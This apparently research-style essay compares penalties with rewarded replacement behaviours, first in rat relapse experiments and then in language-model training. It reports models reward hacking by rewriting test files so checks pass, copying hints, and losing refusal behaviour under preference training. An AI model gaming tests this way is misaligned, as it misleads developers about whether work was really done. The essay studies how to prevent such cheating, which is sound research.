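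A behavior's reward can't always be removed outside the laboratory. For example, a drug still has its effect on a person who risks losing a job by taking it. Nall, Rung and Shahan (2019), in *Resurgence of a Target Behavior Suppressed by a Combination of Punishment*, therefore let rats keep earning food from the target lever while pressing it also produced mild foot shocks. One of two groups could also earn food by poking their noses into a hole. When all the food and shocks ended, only the rats that had learned this replacement behavior returned to the lever.

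Nall and Shahan (2019), in *Resurgence of punishment-suppressed cocaine seeking in rats*, found the same pattern when the lever delivered cocaine and the replacement behavior earned food pellets. After the shocks ended, cocaine seeking returned only in rats that had also stopped receiving food for the replacement behavior.

The experiments identify the loss of the replacement's reward as the cause of the relapse. They don't establish that a penalty alone leads to less drug seeking in total. The rats that received only shocks did not relapse, but they had no replacement to lose, so the test was a milder change for them. Treatment may also have left them with more of the old behavior, which would make any later rise look smaller.

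In a second cocaine experiment, pressing the lever still produced both cocaine and shocks during the test, whereas the first experiment's test had stopped both. Neither group showed resurgence when the replacement stopped earning food. The natural explanation is that a penalty prevents relapse for as long as it continues, but the continued cocaine could also account for the result. An experiment that ended the cocaine but kept the shocks would test the effect of the penalty alone.

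### Penalizing the replacement

A penalty can also cause resurgence if it falls on the replacement behavior. Fontes, Todorov and Shahan (2018), in *Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence*, kept giving the usual reward for the replacement but also punished it with foot shocks, which they made more intense from session to session. The target behavior came back, mostly at the higher intensities. When they repeated the sequence twice more, it tended to come back at the lowest intensity.

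*Punishment-induced resurgence* (Redner, Kestner and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in two small experiments. Four rats received shocks that rose gradually from 0.1 to 0.5 milliamperes, and three others received shocks of 0.6 milliamperes from the start. All seven returned to the lever they had stopped pressing, even though nose poking still produced food.

In some of these cases, the rats poked less often but earned food as frequently as before. Food became available after waits that averaged 30 seconds, so a rat that poked more slowly could still collect nearly all of it. The old behavior can therefore return without any loss of food.

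That is hard to explain with the context account, at least if food is the signal, because the food kept coming. A shock is also a change in conditions, but Fontes and colleagues argue that their overall results are difficult to reconcile with the context account. The choice account offers a simpler explanation, in which shocks make the replacement worth less and so raise the target's share of the total value. Because shocks could also make an animal more restless in general, a third response that had never earned food would be as useful a control here as it was in Epstein's experiment.

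In practice, a child who has learned to ask for help instead of screaming may ask at a bad moment and get scolded. Even if asking still brings help in the end, the scolding has made it a worse option, and the child may start screaming again.

### Penalized behavior in other surroundings

Penalties also fail to protect against renewal. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats first pressed a lever for alcohol in one chamber. In a second chamber, pressing still delivered alcohol but sometimes also a shock, and the rats pressed less. Back in the first chamber, they pressed more again, although the lever now delivered neither alcohol nor shocks. Experiments with cocaine gave the same result.

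The rats had learned that pressing led to shocks, and this affected them much less outside the second chamber. They had not merely become afraid of that chamber, since random shocks there, unrelated to pressing, did not reduce their alcohol intake.

This resembles renewal after extinction, but the two involve somewhat different brain mechanisms. Temporarily silencing the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, reduced the return of cocaine seeking after extinction but increased it after a penalty. Marchant and colleagues suggest that such differences can be expected because in extinction the animal learns to stop when there is no drug, whereas under a penalty it learns to hold back while the drug is still available.

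It is less clear whether penalties make renewal worse. The zebrafish study also tested renewal by returning the fish to the setting where they had learned the behavior. Fish that had received shocks during extinction showed more renewal than fish that had gone through extinction alone, the reverse of what happened with resurgence. But the two groups were responding at different rates when the test began, which makes their increases hard to compare. If one group starts at 1 response a minute and another at 4, and both reach 10, the first rises by 9 and the second by 6, even though both respond at the same rate in the test. Kuroda and colleagues say that the difference in starting rates complicates the result.

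### Penalty alone against replacement alone

Most of these experiments compare replacement training with and without a penalty, while those by Nall and colleagues compare penalties with and without a replacement. None compares a penalty alone with a replacement alone, which is the comparison needed to choose between them.

The second kind of comparison does show an advantage of replacements during treatment. According to *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, rats were better able to hold back from penalized cocaine responses when they could poke their noses for sugar instead. A penalty adds a bad consequence to one behavior but doesn't provide another way to get a reward, as a replacement does. Penalties can suppress a behavior sooner, though, which may matter a great deal if a child is injuring himself or attacking others.

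These are reasons to combine penalties with rewarded replacement behaviors in some cases, but not to expect the combination to erase the old behavior. Penalized behavior returned in the original surroundings, and in most experiments it also returned when the replacement was no longer rewarded. There is stronger evidence for reducing resurgence by alternating sessions with and without reward for the replacement, as Shahan and colleagues did, than by adding a temporary penalty.

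A direct comparison of penalties and replacement behaviors would need at least three groups, one with a penalty, one with a replacement and one with extinction alone. A fair relapse test is harder to choose, because ending the replacement's reward affects only the replacement group, and ending the penalty affects only the penalty group. Changing the surroundings or waiting a few weeks would test all three groups in the same way. The results should also include how often the target behavior occurred during treatment, because the behavior could do more harm during a slow treatment than during a later relapse.

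## Penalties and replacement behaviors in training language models

The argument for replacement behaviors is that penalizing a behavior suppresses it without removing it, so it tends to return, and that rewarding a replacement prevents the return. By this argument, developers who catch a model copying hints should reward it for working out its answers instead of penalizing the copying.

Suppressing a behavior often leaves its basis in the model, but this can happen without a penalty. The network that Luo and colleagues trained retained knowledge of the deleted rules long after it had stopped using them, although nobody had penalized it for using them. Suppressed behaviors also return, most reliably after further training or on inputs that the suppression didn't cover. Replacement training has both of these weaknesses too.

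The argument therefore depends on whether rewarding a replacement prevents the old behavior from returning, and resurgence is the best-known evidence that it may not. A rat that has been generously rewarded for a replacement behavior goes back to the old lever once the rewards stop. Replacement is the better method for models only if training on it has a more lasting effect than a penalty does.

### Turner's argument against prohibitions

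Turner's 2022 post, *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, gives a reason to think it would. Turner describes a baby who learns to drink juice when it is in front of her. Later, when juice is nearby but out of view, she turns, sees it and drinks it, and so learns to turn toward juice. Then she learns to go to where the juice is. Each habit leads her into situations where the earlier habits earn a reward, and together they develop into an ability to plan.

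Turner argues that a rule against killing can't grow like this, because refraining from killing someone doesn't lead an AI to more situations where it can practice the rule. The rule stays simple while the AI's other goals become more sophisticated, until the AI pursues those goals with a plan that gets around the rule, perhaps because the killing isn't prominent enough in the plan to trigger it. Turner advises training an AI to want to protect people. Turner admits that the central step of the argument is a guess, and still called it one when republishing the post as *robustness of positive values*.

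A commenter called tailcalled replied that the real difference is how much the AI's choices affect its reward. An AI that always stays far from killing anyone gets the same result whatever it does, so training has nothing to strengthen. But the same is true of a person who always carries a juice dispenser, and of a person in a desert with no juice. This literally happens in GRPO, which makes no change when every answer in a group earns the same reward. If tailcalled is right, training does no more to strengthen a replacement that always succeeds than a prohibition that is never tested.

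Another commenter doubted that rewards and penalties differ in principle, since only the difference in reward between two actions should affect the choice. This is exactly true in GRPO. If three honest answers earn 1 and one copied answer earns 0, the advantages are +0.58 for each honest answer and −1.73 for the copied one. If the honest answers earn 0 and the copied one earns −1, the advantages are the same. So if the model only does one of these two things, rewarding the replacement and penalizing the target are the same training run.

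Turner answered that this holds only for a perfectly trained policy. In practice, a reward strengthens whatever produced the behavior and a penalty weakens it, so the two can lead to different habits during training. This is correct for a single training step without GRPO's normalization.

### What a penalty does to the other outputs

When a language model produces output a and training assigns that output the advantage A, the score of every output j changes by:

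Δz_j = η A (1[j = a] − p_j)

Here z_j is the score of output j, p_j is its probability, and η is the learning rate. The term 1[j = a] equals 1 for the output the model produced and 0 for all others. A positive A raises the score of the output produced and lowers all other scores. A negative A does the reverse, and because each other output's score rises in proportion to its current probability, a penalty raises the score of the most likely alternative the most.

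Suppose the exam model guesses 60% of the time, copies hints 30% and works honestly 10%. The table shows the effect of one step with η set to 1, which is far larger than in real training.

| Output | Before | After a penalty (A = −1) for copying | After a reward (A = +1) for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 60% | 80.8% | 41.3% |
| Copying hints (target) | 30% | 11.0% | 27.9% |
| Honest work (replacement) | 10% | 8.2% | 30.8% |

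The penalty reduces copying much more than the reward does, but it also makes honest work rarer. The score for honest work rose by 0.1, while the score for guessing rose by 0.6. Rewarding honest work avoids this problem, but the model must first produce some honest work, or someone must supply examples.

The formula for the best policy under a reference penalty shows where such training would end. As before, the reference policy copies 60% of the time, works honestly 10% and does something else 30%, and β is 0.1. Penalizing copying by 0.5 multiplies its weight by exp(−0.5/0.1) = exp(−5), or about 0.0067. The weights are then 0.004 for copying, 0.1 for honest work and 0.3 for other behavior.

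| Incentive | Copying hints (target) | Honest work (replacement) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0.5 for honest work | 3.8% | 94.3% | 1.9% |
| Penalty of 0.5 for copying | 1.0% | 24.7% | 74.2% |
| Both | 0.03% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Neither | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |

Even an unlimited penalty for copying could not raise honest work above 25%, because it does not change the one-to-three ratio of honest work to other behavior. Whether that is acceptable depends on the other behavior, which could be admitting that the question is too hard or cheating in a different way.

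When either the penalty or the reward for honest work ends, the optimum goes back to 60% copying. In this kind of training, rewarding a replacement behavior therefore gives no more protection against a return to copying than a penalty does.

### When a penalty alone is enough

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two incentives separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from its right answers, each with a reward of +1, and another only from its wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. They had to turn off reward normalization, which would have reduced identical rewards to zero. They then measured how many test problems each version solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

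| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their usual size | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training with penalties alone did almost as well as GRPO on the first attempt at MATH, and it preserved the variety of the model's answers, which training with rewards alone reduced. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are weaker evidence because the contest has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 points. With Qwen3-4B, penalties alone raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, matching GRPO, while rewards alone did not improve the model.

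The result also bears on the dispute under Turner's post. A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones differs from a reward of 0 and −1 only by a constant, so on average the two rules should push the weights in roughly the same direction. Yet the trained models differed, which fits Turner's reply. Chance in sampling is a likely reason. With eight attempts per problem, a reward strengthens whichever right answers happen to come up and weakens all the others, including other right answers. Over many rounds, the right answers sampled early come to dominate. But the model trained with penalties was the more flexible one, which is not what one would expect from Turner's view of prohibitions.

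*EAPO* (2026) found the same contrast in open-ended question answering with Qwen3-8B. The model's outputs quickly became more uniform when it was trained on good answers alone, but stayed varied when it was trained on bad answers alone.

Penalties probably worked so well in mathematics because the model was already good at it. It solved 63% of the MATH problems on its first attempt before this training, so when a penalty made a wrong answer less likely, much of the probability went to right ones. A model that has learned to copy hints in most of its answers may have no good alternative that is already likely. Zhu and colleagues also weren't trying to remove a trained habit, and they didn't test whether the errors returned. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of penalties alone, but not when they included the small rewards.

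Penalizing a whole answer also penalizes the parts that were fine. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) points out that a wrong solution contains many words the model was rightly sure of, such as "The answer is". Penalizing these words adds noise and can damage the model's language ability without correcting the mistake. The useful part of the penalty falls on words where the model was undecided.

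### When the probability goes somewhere worse

Direct preference optimization (DPO) seems to combine a replacement behavior with a penalty. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to widen the gap between their log probabilities. This can go badly wrong because the gap can widen while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then has to go to other answers.

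In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". During training, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Their explanation is geometric. A model represents each word as a vector, and a word's score depends on the inner product of its vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves that state along the difference between the preferred and rejected words. In a made-up example, let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" be (4, −1) and "Yes" be (−3, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (−1, 2). Adding it to the state changes the inner product by −1 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +5 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" rises while both fall, because the subtraction cancels most of what the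 two negative words have in common.

The researchers then trained two chat models to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and when only one was a refusal, it was the preferred answer. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so training mostly made one refusal less likely relative to another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most, by a measure based on the model's internal states, prevented the drop. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

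Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the underlying mechanism the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an output that is already unlikely, nearly all other outputs can become less likely too, and the lost probability goes to the most likely one. In their experiments, every type of answer they tracked became less likely during direct preference optimization (DPO), including the preferred answers, while the log probability of the words the model already favored at each position rose from −113 to −63.

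Their odd remedy was to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before starting DPO. This made the rejected answers more likely at first, so the later penalty no longer fell on outputs the model would almost never have produced. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model to the standard one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the effect to DPO's penalty on rejected answers, but proposes changing the optimizer.

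This problem affects reinforcement learning less, because it penalizes answers the model has just produced, which are usually not very unlikely. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined what penalties contribute over a whole training run. They used inner products of gradients to check whether each update had moved the model toward the final model's answers to new prompts. When training used only penalties, they steadily moved the model toward its final answers. In GRPO, the penalties mostly offset the effect of the rewards, which may help the model keep trying alternatives. Predicting the outcome of a full training run from the one-step formula is therefore risky, even though the formula is correct for each step.

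The results on preference training suggest that the exam model's replacement behavior has to be clearly different from the target behavior. A copied answer and an honest one may share most of their reasoning and differ only near the end. If developers used such pairs for DPO, some of the probability could go to answers that are neither copied nor honest.

### What demonstrations teach

Developers can avoid negative updates by training the model on examples of the replacement behavior. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that examples of good conduct are often not enough. Training on 10,000 such transcripts that closely resembled their tests left misbehavior at 15%. They then generated new transcripts with instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts the model also explained why it behaved well,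 and training on them reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

The explanations mattered just as much in the chats about users' ethical dilemmas. The misbehavior rate was about 1% after training on the full version of those chats. It rose to 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents describing a different set of values, and then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models generalized from the same examples to different values. What a model learns from a replacement behavior can evidently depend on its earlier training.

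Kutasov and colleagues also found that models first trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. But that later training rewarded harmless behavior, so it resembled continued treatment more than the end of a reward. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. The study also had no group that received penalties alone, so it doesn't show which of the two approaches works better.

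Demonstrations can even introduce the behavior they are supposed to replace. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as two files, one for the solution and one with the test that checks it. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the files so that the test passed anyway. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test, only two learned to cheat.

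The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were cheats, before the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to.

How the examples were selected may have made this worse. According to Khalifa and colleagues, o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept only the solutions that passed the test, as many developers do, so the models saw some examples of cheating on problems that were too hard but none of admitting defeat. A developer who trains a replacement behavior only on cases where it succeeds also risks leaving out examples of admitting defeat.

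### How far a penalty reaches

Penalties can be just as narrow. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that keeps a growing list of bad patterns, such as asking several questions at once in simulated clinical counseling, and penalizes the model for each one. Without penalties, the average number of these patterns per reply almost tripled during training. With the method, an unwanted pattern could still grow as fast as it did without penalties, even when other patterns were penalized, until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered it.

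Cheating, by contrast, can spread beyond the task where a model learned it. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on the puzzle also cheated on other coding tests that weren't in their training. A developer who penalizes cheating only on the task where it first appeared should therefore check whether it persists on other tasks.

### If the weights stay frozen after training

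If a model will never be trained again, resurgence is not a reason to choose either penalties or replacement behaviors over the other, because ending a reward or a penalty can't change fixed weights. The choice should depend on how well each method suppresses the behavior across the inputs the model will get and how the training affects the model's other abilities.

The study by He and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Its nearest equivalent of a pure penalty, gradient ascent, either left much of the cheating in place or destroyed the model's ability to answer. Demonstrations could work well, and so could GRPO, which mixes reward and penalty. Together with the results on preference training, this is a good reason not to rely on penalties alone when the model's next most likely behavior is unknown or bad, though that reason is unrelated to relapse.

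Developers of commercial models already combine penalties with reinforcement of replacement behaviors. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a production model, describes penalties for faulty tool calls and formatting errors, even in runs that otherwise succeed. To balance these penalties, the training program reinforces error-free parts of successful runs more and punishes error-free parts of failed runs less. According to the report, this is done because too much negative pressure can make the model's outputs increasingly random.

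If the fixed model can read about its failures, training also has to cover what it should do after a failure. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained only on honest work that succeeds to stay honest when an error message appears. The training examples should include honest attempts that fail and end in a plain report of the failure. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found an internal signal that grows stronger as a task goes badly, which might help developers find suitable cases.

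### If training continues

When a model keeps learning from rewards, the size of each incentive matters more than whether it is a reward or a penalty. *hacktrace* (2026) tested penalties based on two automatic detectors of cheating in programming tasks. After the penalty, a cheating solution that passed the tests still earned 0.56 with one detector and 0.66 with the other, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. Cheating therefore remained the best option on problems that no honest solution could pass. To change that, the penalties would have had to be at least 0.64 and 0.74 larger, respectively.

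Developers could instead try to fix this with a replacement, by giving the model a reward of 0.6 for honestly reporting that it can't solve the problem. With the first detector, that beats cheating. But if a correct solution earns 1 and a failed attempt earns −0.08, the report also beats an honest attempt on any problem the model has less than a 63% chance of solving, so the model would learn to give up too easily. A larger penalty that pushes the reward for cheating below zero lets developers lower the reward for a report to 0 and still have it beat cheating. The report then beats an honest attempt only when the chance of success is below about 7%.

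However, a larger penalty does more harm when the detector makes a mistake. One of the two detectors, which relied on self-reports, lowered the reward for passing honest solutions by an average of 0.6. In rats, shocks for the replacement behavior were enough to bring the old behavior back. Here, cheating did not clearly return, and stayed at about 1% on new problems with either detector. The honest success rate was lower with the self-report detector (16.8% against 21.5%), but with seven pairs of runs the difference could be due to chance.

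Maintaining the incentive not to cheat is partly an organizational problem. A later team may keep the tests that reward working code but drop the detector because it is slow or makes mistakes. Training would then reward cheating again, and if the cheating returned, that would be reacquisition. Rewarding honest work wouldn't prevent this if passing the tests is the only sign of honest work.

No one has yet shown whether behavior that a model learned through approval lasts longer than behavior it learned through penalties once training rewards only task success. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes part of an experiment that could test this. One open model would train first on human feedback and then on rewards only for completing tasks, another would train in the reverse order, and the length of each phase would vary. The paper also proposes testing whether training can produce something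 like a hard prohibition, by checking whether the model still follows a rule in situations outside its training range. Testing Turner's claim would require two versions of the feedback phase, one that rewards helping people and one that penalizes harming them, with equal rates of harm at the end of that phase.
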